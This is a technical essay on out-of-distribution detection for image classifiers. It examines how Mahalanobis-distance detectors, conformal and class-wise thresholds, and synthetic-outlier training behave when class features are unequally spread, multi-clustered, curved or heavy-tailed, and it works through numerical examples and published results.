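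The overlap is much worse in 1,024 dimensions. The virtual outliers lie at a distance of about 34.7, and about 16% of a class that follows the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom lies farther out. The true density at a virtual outlier is therefore higher than at about one in six real members of the class, yet the network would learn to reject the region around it.

### Thresholds from held-out data work for any shape

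The usual remedy for unreliable theoretical thresholds is to set the threshold on held-out ID data. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to the output of any model, makes this precise. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the version for outlier detection. It requires $n$ ID inputs, called the calibration set, that played no part in training the network or fitting the score. If $s$ is a score that is higher for stranger inputs, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

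$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where the count runs over the calibration inputs. The detector rejects $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most 0.05.

With 999 calibration inputs, the detector rejects a new input if its score is among the 50 highest of all 1,000 scores. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the others, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This rate doesn't depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the score.

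The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution that here has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this by splitting about 530,000 spare house-number images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measuring each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining images. With a target of 10%, the 53 rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution.

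A user who can't accept the risk of an unlucky calibration set can choose a stricter rule. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, the detector has a 90% chance of keeping that rate at or below 5% if it rejects only the top 41 ranks instead of the top 50.

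Conformal thresholds control the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed outliers. A score that ignored the input and returned a random number would have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but it would miss 95% of OOD inputs. Karzanov and Detyniecki warn that conformal tests can often miss outliers if the score is weak. The circle in the toy example shows a milder form of this problem, since it has the same false-alarm rate as the ellipse but accepts an area more than a third larger.

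### Classes with unequal spread

Even when the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, the rates for individual classes can also differ widely. For example, two equally common classes might each have one normally distributed feature and be too far apart to overlap. The narrow class has a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class has one of 3. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.24.

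A threshold set on held-out data to reject 5% of all ID inputs lies about 4.9 units, or 2.2 pooled standard deviations, from each class centre. It rejects 10% of the wide class and almost none of the narrow one. The detector therefore accepts an unknown object four units from the narrow class's centre, even though only about one in 16,000 members of that class lies that far out. It also rejects a member of the wide class five units from its centre, which is only 1.7 of that class's standard deviations.

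(The chi-squared threshold would reject 7.2% overall, even though both classes are perfectly normal. Pooling normal classes of unequal spread produces a heavy-tailed mixture, so heavy tails in pooled data do not prove that any single class has them.)

A user who knows each class's spread can correct the score in at least two ways, by measuring distance in the class's own standard deviations or by comparing the fitted densities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that when covariances differ, the Mahalanobis distance alone no longer gives the density, so the score also needs a term for the logarithm of the covariance's determinant. All three rules below have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

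| Rule | Narrow class rejected | Wide class rejected | Total length accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled distance | Almost 0% | 10% | 19.7 |
| Distance in each class's own deviations | 5% | 5% | 15.7 |
| Density | 2.1% | 7.9% | 15.2 |

If OOD inputs are spread evenly along the line, the number a rule misses is proportional to the length it accepts, so the pooled rule misses 30% more than the density rule. But the density rule also treats the classes unequally, because rejecting the low-density edges of a wide class excludes more of the line per false alarm. Users who want equal treatment have to give up about 3% in detection in this example.

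When false-alarm rates differ between classes, the overall rate also depends on the mix of classes. If nine in ten ID inputs come from the wide class after deployment, the pooled rule's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9%. The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because the new inputs don't come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that acceptance rates under a single threshold differed widely between classes on real networks. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, a single threshold for a k-nearest-neighbour score accepted only 32.5% of the worst-affected class and 100% of another. That score uses the distance to nearby training points and assumes no shape for the data, so detectors without a Gaussian assumption can also treat classes unevenly.

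To fix this, they set a separate threshold for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this brought every class's acceptance rate to between 94.9% and 95.0%. The rates would normally vary much more in a fresh sample of 1,000 images per class, so they probably measured acceptance on the same images they used to set the thresholds. For the Mahalanobis score, they reported only the share of OOD inputs missed, which changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points across six networks. Separate thresholds therefore made detection only slightly worse on average, if at all, and sometimes improved it.

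In conformal prediction, Mondrian calibration means calibrating each group separately. Valid p-values should average about 0.5. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports that, with ordinary calibration, the average p-value of background events in particle physics varied from 0.66 in one group to 0.33 in another. Calibrating each of the six groups separately brought every average to 0.5.

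Detection rates can still differ between classes when false-alarm rates are equal. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies Mondrian calibration to a classifier for the spectra of astronomical objects. At a target false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the system detected every rare object in all but one of the predicted classes. In that class, which received most of the misclassified blazars, quasars and novae, it detected 91.9% of the rare objects.

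Small classes limit this approach. With $n$ calibration inputs in a class, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a test at the 5% level can never reject an input when $n$ is below 19. With exactly 19, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 5% target.

Separate thresholds correct the one-dimensional example, but with more features they can only resize each class's ellipsoid. If classes stretch in different directions, each needs its own covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) fitted separate covariances but pulled them towards the shared one to reduce overfitting. On near-OOD data, this raised the AUROC from 89.8% to 90.6% for CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 79.3% to 70.7% for ImageNet.

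### Unequal spread and artificial outliers

In outlier synthesis, a shared covariance places the outliers at the same distance from the centre of every class. In the one-dimensional example, that distance is 3.89 pooled standard deviations, or 8.7 units, which is 8.7 standard deviations for the narrow class but only 2.9 for the wide one. About 0.4% of the wide class therefore lies beyond its own outliers, compared with the intended 0.01%. The narrow class has a broad gap between its real data and its outliers, so training gives the network no direct signal about unknown objects there.

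Much smaller differences in spread are enough to cause trouble in 1,024 dimensions, where virtual outliers lie only 8% farther out than typical draws. If a class's standard deviation is more than 8% above the pooled one in every direction, most of its real members lie farther from its mean than its virtual outliers do. For example, if two classes had standard deviations of 1 and 3 in every direction, members of the narrow class would lie about 32 units from their mean and members of the wide class about 96, while the outliers of both would lie at about 77. Training on these outliers would then place the start of the unknown region closer to the wide class's centre than any of its real members.

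Such differences are plausible because Linderman and colleagues found that ImageNet classes tend to be wider or narrower than average across most features at once. One of their models gives each class a single number that scales all its variances. VOS could use a similar number to move each class's outliers closer to or farther from the class mean, which would require far less data than estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class.

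## What happens when a class has several clusters or a curved shape?

Many class labels cover things that look different, such as "boat" in PASCAL VOC, which includes both kayaks and ferries. If a network places them in separate clusters, the class mean falls between the two, where there may be no boats. A class's features can also lie along a curve, for instance if they change gradually as an object turns. Two small examples show what a fitted normal distribution does in each case.

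### Two clusters

Suppose a class has a single feature. Half of its members follow a normal distribution centred at −4 and half follow one centred at +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class mean is 0. The class variance is the variance within a cluster plus the squared distance from a cluster's centre to the class mean, or 1 + 16 = 17, so a normal distribution fitted to the class has a standard deviation of 4.12.

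The midpoint has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score, although almost no member of the class lies there. The true density there is about 1,500 times lower than at a cluster centre, but the fitted density is 1.6 times higher. The fitted distribution has 37% of its mass between −2 and 2, where only 2.3% of the data lie.

Setting the threshold from held-out data cannot fix this, because the score depends only on the distance from zero, so the detector always accepts a single interval centered on zero. To accept 95% of the class, that interval must run from about −5.6 to 5.6, a length of about 11.3. The best rule with the same false-alarm rate would accept two intervals, from −5.96 to −2.04 and from 2.04 to 5.96, with a total length of about 7.8.

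The Mahalanobis detector performs worst when unknown objects are concentrated in the gap between clusters. Suppose an unknown class is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The detector's FPR95 is then almost 100% and its AUROC is 0.5%, so it almost always ranks an unknown object as more familiar than a real member. A score based on the true density would have an FPR95 of 4% and an AUROC of 99%.

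Outlier synthesis fails differently, because the least likely draws from the fitted distribution almost never fall between the clusters. The least likely of 10,000 draws lands near −16 or +16, 12 within-cluster standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre. Keeping more draws doesn't help, because those between −2 and 2 have the highest fitted densities and so are kept last. A rule that keeps the *t* least likely draws would reach them only when *t* is about 6,300. By then, it would also have kept about 4,800 draws that lie 2 to 6 units from zero, where nearly all the real members are.

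If a user knew about the clusters and fitted a normal distribution to each, the extreme draws for the right-hand cluster would land near 0.1 or 7.9. Some outliers would then fall in the gap between the clusters, and others would lie just outside the class.

With a shared covariance, a divided class also causes the problems of unequal spread described earlier. Suppose the divided class is one of ten equally common classes, all far apart, and each of the other nine forms a single cluster with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that rejects 5% of all ID inputs then rejects half of the divided class and almost nothing from the other nine, but still accepts the empty midpoint between the divided class's clusters.

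### A ring

A curved class might consist of two-dimensional points spread evenly in all directions around the origin, at an average distance of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian fitted to these points has its mean at the origin. Its variance along each axis is half the average squared distance, or 50.1, so its standard deviation is 7.1.

The contours of this fit are circles around the origin, so the detector accepts a whole disc. A disc that holds 95% of the class has a radius of 10.8 and an area of about 368 square units. The band between radii 9.02 and 10.98 also holds 95% of the class, but its area is only about 123. The hole inside that band makes up roughly 70% of what the detector accepts. (The chi-squared threshold would be looser still, with a radius of 17.3 and an area of 943.)

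A better choice of mean and covariance would not solve the problem. The accepted region is always a solid ellipse, and a solid ellipse that excludes the ring's centre lies entirely on one side of some line through that centre, so it can hold at most half of the ring. Similarly, an interval that excludes the midpoint between the two clusters can hold at most one of them.

The least likely of 10,000 draws lands near radius 30. The outliers therefore lie about 20 units beyond the ring, or 40 times its radial standard deviation, and none land in the hole. Only one real member in 10,000 lies beyond radius 11.9.

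### What a network learns from these outliers

In both examples, the density model causes the detector to accept an empty region inside the class at scoring time. During training, the artificial outliers lie too far away for the detector to learn a tight outer boundary, and none of them fall in the empty region.

According to *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), such training should teach the network to reject the region where the ID density falls below a chosen level. The paper sets that level so that 5% of ID data lie in the region. For the two clusters, the region consists of the values below −5.96, between −2.04 and 2.04, and above 5.96. Outliers just inside the region's four edges would be the most informative, but VOS places none near any of those edges.

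On the outer sides of the clusters, the virtual outliers don't determine exactly where the boundary goes. A queue of 1,000 real members would seldom contain one beyond 8, and about 99% of the virtual outliers lie beyond 14. A network can put its boundary anywhere in between and still separate the training points perfectly. An unknown object at 10, six standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre, could therefore fall on either side of the boundary. The network still learns to reject objects very far from the class, which may help explain why plain Gaussian noise gave VOS nearly half of its improvement on PASCAL VOC.

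The training signal is misleading in the gap between −2 and 2. About 23 of the 1,000 real members lie there, mostly near the edges, and no virtual outliers do. Every example in the gap is therefore labeled "real", and a flexible network trained on them would confidently accept the whole region. More training data would not change this, because the extra points in the gap would have the same label.

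The energy score adds another restriction: at any point on the straight line between two outliers, the energy is at least as high as the lower of their two energies. This is because the class scores are weighted sums of the features, so each score changes at a constant rate along the line. The log of the sum of their exponentials can therefore curve upwards but never downwards, and the energy, which is its negative, can curve downwards but never upwards.

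Since high energy is supposed to mean OOD, no threshold on the raw energy can reject outliers at $x = -16$ and $x = 16$ while accepting the clusters between them. VOS can get round this with $\phi$, the small network it applies to the energy. Suppose that two classes have the scores $x$ and $-x$. The energy is −16 at the outliers, −4 at the cluster centres and −0.7 at the midpoint. The network $\phi$ can learn to classify an energy of −16 as an outlier and −4 as real. If it continues that trend, it will classify −0.7 as even more clearly real, and so accept points in the gap between the clusters.

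Tao and colleagues apply their version of $\phi$ to the whole feature vector, which removes this restriction. But training still doesn't push a more flexible network to reject points in a gap unless some outliers fall there.

Distant outliers can also fall among the members of another class, because VOS evaluates each draw's density only under the class it came from. If another class were centred at +16, about half of the divided class's outliers would land among the other class's members, and training would push the network to reject those members.

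### Published demonstrations

Du and colleagues illustrate VOS with a two-dimensional toy example in which virtual outliers make the classifier uncertain everywhere except near the data. They generated the data from three normal distributions, one per class, so the example shows how the method works when its Gaussian assumption holds, but not what happens when a class has several clusters or a curved shape.

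In the statistics paper *Kernel Outlier Detection*, Dağıdır, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2025) scattered 800 regular points around a circle, then added a cluster of 100 outliers inside it and 100 more near a larger circle. They scored every point with the Stahel–Donoho outlyingness. This measure projects the data onto a line, divides the point's distance from the median by a robust measure of spread, and takes the largest value over all possible lines. The inner outliers scored much lower than the regular points.

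The measure uses medians, so the failure cannot be due to a few extreme points distorting the fit. In the ring example above, a typical member would have an outlyingness of about 0.95 and the empty centre would have 0. Dağıdır and colleagues attribute the failure to the assumption that regular data are elliptical, and they propose transforming the data first so that a straight line can separate the three groups.

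Robust estimation can introduce a new error when a class has several clusters. *Outlier detection on a real data set*, an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, compares three methods on chemical measurements of wines. When the two features are ash and malic acid, the data form a main cluster and a smaller group. The smaller group distorts the ordinary covariance estimate, while the robust estimate concentrates on the main cluster.

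Rejecting the smaller group is desirable if it is contamination, but not if it is a legitimate part of the class. If a class has two equal clusters, a robust fit to the tightest half of the data would fit one cluster and reject the other completely.

The wine data form a banana shape when plotted by flavanoids and colour intensity. In scikit-learn's example, the robust method seems to find the centre well but has trouble with the covariance. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary without assuming a shape, follows the data better, but its result depends on a width parameter that is hard to set. According to the same example, separate clusters are much harder to spot with many features than in a two-dimensional plot.

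*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* has a similar toy figure with points along the edge of an ellipse. A single normal distribution fits these points very poorly, but a mixture of ten follows the edge closely. The paper includes the figure because natural data may lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

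#### The NCIS toy figures

*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) illustrates the problem for outlier synthesis. Its method, NCIS, samples outlying vectors, which an image generator turns into training images. One figure uses a toy example to compare three ways of choosing the vectors.

Dream-OOD, an earlier method and the simplest of the three, fits a spherical normal distribution to each class. The linear method looks for straight directions along which a class hardly varies, which is like fitting a flattened ellipsoid. NCIS uses an invertible network to bend the space, fits a normal distribution there, and maps extreme samples back to the original space. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude from the figure that the spherical and linear models are too inflexible, but that NCIS's curved model can place outliers successfully.

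Another figure shows the bending on three toy classes. For each class, the network moves the data so that members of that class have nearly the same vertical coordinate. A point off this horizontal line is outside the class, even if it is close to the class mean in the original space.

A third figure shows how to control the distance of the outliers by adding a constant to the fitted variances. Suppose a straightened class has a variance of 50 along its length and 0.25 across it. Adding 1 to both raises the standard deviation across the class from 0.5 to 1.12 but barely changes the one along it, from 7.07 to 7.14. The added spread is therefore almost entirely in the direction that leads out of the class. In the ring example, the fitted normal distribution has the same large spread in every direction, so adding a constant does not favor the directions that lead out of the class.

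The linear and curved models use the same image representation, so comparing them isolates the effect of shape better than comparing Dream-OOD with NCIS, which represent images differently. On CIFAR-100, replacing the linear model with the curved one lowered the average FPR95 from 20.2% to 18.6%, a much smaller difference than one might expect from the toy figures.

Doorenbos and colleagues describe their curved model, NCIS, as able to represent arbitrary distributions, but this is too strong for a ring or two separate clusters. A continuous, invertible map cannot split a shape or make a hole in it. The high-density region of the normal distribution is a solid ellipsoid, so it remains one connected piece without a hole after mapping back. NCIS can follow a crescent well, but it can only approximate a ring with a nearly closed C, or two clusters with two blobs joined by a thin strip.

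*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* could place outliers near some gaps between clusters without modelling those gaps. Karzanov and Detyniecki create outliers by moving along the directions in which a class varies least, while staying near the class centre. If a class has two clusters side by side, its centre is in the gap, so these outliers would land just above or below the gap. This would be luck, since the method doesn't check whether the class has more than one cluster.

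### Does training merge the clusters?

Real features may not have such gaps, because classification training rewards a network for treating all members of a class alike. Each class's features tend to shrink towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse, and this seems likely to erase any subgroups.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained an 18-layer ResNet on only the five new labels. The features collapsed into five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. These smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

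To measure how much of the original structure remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions and used k-means to divide each of the five groups in two. They then trained a linear classifier on the original features with the ten reconstructed labels. It was over 93% accurate on the ten original classes, about as good as a network trained on the real labels. They also proved that clusters with the same label remain separable in a simple network trained on a mixture of normal distributions.

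A Mahalanobis detector's performance on a class with several clusters depends on the gap between the clusters relative to the width of each one. The small size of the remaining clusters does not help, because Mahalanobis distances stay the same when a whole class shrinks.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that the gap is empty, though. In one dimension, the best possible classifier could tell apart two equally wide normal clusters 93% of the time if their centres were three standard deviations apart, but the density halfway between them would still be about two-thirds of its peak. The clusters in the experiment are probably farther apart than that, since some of the errors must be confusions between pairs, but airplanes and dogs also differ more than the subgroups of most real classes would.

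### What changes with many features?

A gap between clusters that matters greatly in one dimension can have almost no effect when there are hundreds of other features. Suppose the two clusters differ along one direction, and unknown objects lie around the midpoint between them. Each cluster and the unknown objects have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance and of a score based on the true density.

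| Features | Cluster centres | Mahalanobis distance | True density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 100 | ±4 | 48% | 68% |
| 1,024 | ±4 | 49% | 56% |
| 1,024 | ±16 | 49% | Over 99.9% |

With 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis distance no longer makes the unknown objects look especially familiar, but it can't be used to distinguish them from real members. The direction between the clusters adds an average of 1 to a real member's squared distance and almost nothing to an unknown object's. That difference is small compared with the random variation in the other directions, which has a standard deviation of about 45.

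The same variation also makes the gap between the clusters hard to detect even with the true density, unless the clusters are very far apart. If their centres are at ±16, a perfect density model would detect almost every unknown object, but the Mahalanobis distance would still fail because the fitted variance grows with the separation.

High dimensions also change where the virtual outliers land. In 1,024 dimensions, an extreme draw lies slightly farther out in many directions at once, so its position along the line between the clusters is close to that of a typical draw. With centres at ±4, about 35% of the virtual outliers fall between −2 and 2 along that line, compared with 2.3% of the real members. If a ring occupies two of the 1,024 dimensions, about half of the outliers fall inside its hole in those two dimensions.

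So the one-dimensional result that outliers never land between the clusters does not hold in higher dimensions. A flexible network could in principle learn from outliers in the gap that the region is suspicious. VOS may still fail to learn this, because its energy depends only on the class scores. A classifier that gives both clusters the same label does not need the direction that separates them, and if the class scores do not vary along that direction, the energy does not either.

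Gaps might also be harmless if unknown objects differ from the class in other directions. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained a network without labels and measured how well each principal direction of its features separated CIFAR-10 (ID data) from CIFAR-100 (OOD data). The directions with the most variance separated them least well. A wide split between subgroups creates such a high-variance direction. In the example, the variance along it is 17 instead of 1.

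With 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis detector would reject about 99% of an unknown class in the middle of the gap if that class's spread were just 10% larger than the known class's in all the other directions. The unknown class's average squared distance would be about 1,238, compared with a threshold of 1,100.

Newer networks don't all follow the pattern in *SSD*. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) recomputed detection results using only the directions with the most variance or only those with the least. For one vision transformer, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the best FPR95 came mainly from the low-variance directions. Some other networks came close to their best result with only a few high-variance directions. In those networks, accepting points that fall in a gap within a class could cause more outliers to be missed.

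## Are the features of real networks normally distributed?

An accurate classifier can have features that work poorly with the Mahalanobis detector. Müller and Hein compare two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and a ViT-B16 trained with "augreg", a tuned mix of image alterations and penalties against overfitting, classifies 84.5%. But on NINCO, an OOD collection cleaned of ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the less accurate ViT. Müller and Hein suspected that SwinV2-B violates two of the detector's assumptions, that each class's features are normally distributed and that all classes share one covariance.

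### How much should feature lengths vary?

If a class is normally distributed in many dimensions, its feature vectors should have similar lengths. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the class in direction $i$, and $\mu_i$ the position of its mean along that direction. Müller and Hein's formulas for the squared length simplify to

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2=\sum_i(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2),\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|x\|^2=\sum_i(2\lambda_i^2+4\lambda_i\mu_i^2).$$

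Suppose each of 1,024 directions has a variance of 1 and the class mean is 32 units from the origin. The squared length of a feature vector then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the length is about 45.3, give or take 2%.

Feature lengths vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance. If all the variance were in ten directions at right angles to the mean, the variation in length would be 11% instead of 2%. Müller and Hein allowed for this by drawing samples from normal distributions they had fitted to the network's features. The lengths of these samples hardly varied. SwinV2-B's real feature lengths varied far more, both within classes and between class averages, and had heavy tails.

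The differences between class averages are evidence that the classes have unequal covariances. For a class with any distribution, the average squared length of the feature vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus the sum of their variances. The simulated classes have the same means as the real ones, so if a real class and its simulated counterpart differ in average squared length, they must also differ in total variance.

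### Heavy tails and unequal variances

Müller and Hein also checked the shape of the features with quantile plots. They subtracted the class mean from each training image's features, measured the result along one direction, and divided by the standard deviation. They then sorted the more than one million values and plotted each against the value a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Normal data would give a straight diagonal line, and data with heavier tails would bend away from it at the ends. For example, one point in 1,000 lies more than 5.9 standard deviations above the mean in a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 3.1 in a normal distribution. The plots for SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B16, another vision transformer, bent strongly in this way, while those for the augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

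These plots pool 1,000 classes, so the tails might come from classes that are each normal but unequally wide. Müller and Hein measured that inequality separately. They rescaled the features so that the shared covariance $\Sigma$ has a variance of 1 in every direction, and compared each class's covariance $\Sigma_c$ with it:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A_cu)^2\right]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{m(m+2)},\qquad A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

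Here $u$ is a random direction, $m$ is the number of features, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The quantity $u^\top A_cu$ is the relative error in the variance, so 0.5 means the class has 50% more variance in that direction than the model assumes. The score averages the squared error over directions and classes.

SwinV2-B scored 0.26, DeiT3-B16 scored 0.24, and the augreg ViT scored 0.05. The square roots of these scores give the typical error in a class's variance, which is about 51%, 49% and 22% respectively. Chance errors in estimating the class variances would add less than 0.002 to any score, since most ImageNet classes have well over 1,000 training images.

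Unequal class variances can account for some of the tail weight. If SwinV2-B's classes were all normal but differed this much in variance, the pooled features would have an average excess kurtosis of 3 × 0.26 = 0.78. (Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails and is zero for a normal distribution.) A t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom has about the same excess kurtosis. The quantile plots cannot show how much of the tail weight would remain within a single class.

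The score mostly measures whether a class is too wide or too narrow overall. With 1,024 features, a class with 50% too much variance in every direction scores 0.25. A class with 50% too much variance in half of the directions and 50% too little in the other half scores 0.0005, because a random direction mixes the two halves and the errors cancel. The augreg ViT's low score therefore shows that its classes have similar overall widths, but it doesn't show that they stretch in the same directions.

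Even the augreg ViT could cause problems for outlier synthesis. If a class's variance is 22% too large, its standard deviation is about 10% too large. With the ViT's 768 features, the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 10% farther from the class mean than a typical draw, so roughly half of such a class would lie beyond its own virtual outliers.

### Why do plain black images pass as familiar?

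On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance depends largely on the length of the feature vector and increases with it, whether the image is ID or OOD. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of NINCO images, which are OOD, by a constant while leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every NINCO image when the constant was two and accepted every one when it was about half. It also accepted them all when the constant was zero, which made every NINCO feature vector a list of zeros.

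This can happen even if a class is perfectly normal. Let $M$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean to the origin. A typical member lies at a squared distance of about $m$ from the mean, roughly at right angles to the line from the origin. Multiplying its feature vector by $\alpha$ changes its squared distance to about

$$(1-\alpha)^2M+\alpha^2m.$$

With $m$ = 1,024 and $M$ = 600, halving the vector reduces the squared distance from 1,024 to 406, and the zero vector has a squared distance of 600. Both are well below the threshold of about 1,100 that accepts 95% of the class. Doubling the vector raises the squared distance to about 4,700. Müller and Hein rightly note that accepting the zero vector contradicts the intuition of tight clusters around the class means, but this example shows that a wide normal class would accept it too.

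Black or single-colour images have little variation, so they often produce small activations and short feature vectors. Müller and Hein offer this as the reason Mahalanobis detectors miss images that look easy to reject. On many networks, however, ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects tend to have longer feature vectors than ID images. Length can still harm detection of these photographs, because ID images with unusually long vectors also get large distances, which loosens the 95% threshold.

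### Scaling every feature vector to length one

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input's features. It requires no retraining. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD collections, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest average of any score they compared. Part of this drop comes from one ResNet-50, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average improvement would be about 6.5 points.

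The table shows the class-variance score and average FPR95 for seven of the networks, all of which were trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet.

| Network | Variance score, before | After | FPR95, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
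| ViT-B16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Müller and Hein report the variance score and FPR95 for 11 networks. Scaling lowered both in ten of them, so within a network a better fit goes with better detection. Across the networks, however, the correlation between the two before scaling was only about 0.1. EVA02-B14 and ConvNeXtV2-B detected OOD images as well as the augreg ViT did, although their class variances were far less equal. Unequal variances therefore can't be the main reason the detector works on some networks and not others.

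Scaling made detection worse on three of the 44 models. Two are augreg models, the ViT-B16 in the table and the larger ViT-L16, whose FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein found that the feature lengths of these models already varied little, so scaling had little to correct. The augreg2 ViT started from the same pretrained network as the augreg ViT-B16, but its final stage of training used a different learning rate and different image alterations. Its feature lengths varied widely and its FPR95 was twice that of the augreg ViT-B16, so the final stage of training can greatly affect how well a Gaussian fits the features.

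The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose overall FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images. Feature length seems to have helped this network reject far-OOD images, and scaling removes it.

Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. Scaling reduced the failures on SwinV2-B from ten to none. Across all 39 networks they list, the number that passed every test rose from four to 19, but a version of DeiT3-B16 trained only on ImageNet went from 14 failures to 15.

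False alarms also became more evenly spread across classes. With a threshold that rejects 5% of ID test images, SwinV2-B's rejections came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 afterwards. If every image had the same chance of rejection, about 923 classes would have at least one rejection, given ImageNet's usual 50 test images per class, so the false alarms are still more concentrated than chance would explain.

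### Why do points on a sphere fit better?

Vectors scaled to length one lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly normally distributed. In two dimensions, this scaling would bend every class into an arc of a circle, which an ellipse fits poorly. In many dimensions, scaling makes little difference because draws from a normal distribution already lie in a thin shell. If points are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, their positions along any one direction have an excess kurtosis of −0.006, close to the normal distribution's value of 0.

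Scaling each feature vector to unit length can also remove heavy tails. Suppose the network multiplies a normally distributed vector by a random factor that differs from image to image. The factor creates heavy tails, and it makes a class wider if it tends to be large for that class. Scaling cancels this factor exactly, but it would not cancel a factor that multiplied only the deviation from the class mean, as in a t distribution centred on that mean. The results on most networks suggest that much of the variation comes from a factor that multiplies the whole vector. After scaling, the quantile plots moved closer to the diagonal, and SwinV2-B's variance score fell to 0.12, still more than twice the augreg ViT's.

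### Tests on other networks

Lee and colleagues' evidence shows only that the classes are well separated, which can be true whatever their shape. Some researchers still treat the question of normality as settled. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) says that Lee and colleagues had empirically validated the normal assumption, and Lampel, Klein and Sager (2026), in *ProtoSeam*, also credit them with confirming a good fit.

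*Igeood* (2022) tests normality more directly by computing the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normal data, for every feature within every class of a DenseNet image classifier. The averages were close to 1 in the earlier layers, but features in the last block, which most Mahalanobis detectors use, sometimes departed from normality. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) reports the opposite pattern, with a normal model suitable only at the last feature layer. It also shows that even a simple network with three features and four classes of handwritten digits has classes that cannot share a covariance.

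Tests that pool all the classes are weaker evidence about the detector's assumption. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) found that the 2,048 features of the network Inception-v3 are not normal. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, studied three image networks on four datasets. After the first layer, long-tailed distributions fitted single features much better than the normal distribution, and the tails generally grew longer with depth. They appear to have pooled the classes, which can create a long tail by itself. For example, if a feature is normal within each class with a standard deviation of 1, but averages 5 for one class in ten and 0 for the rest, the pooled values are strongly skewed, with an excess kurtosis of 2.4.

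Chapman and Farvardin's second finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that pairs of features were nearly unrelated in their usual range but tended to take extreme values together. Either a random factor that multiplies the whole feature vector or a class that activates both features would have this effect.

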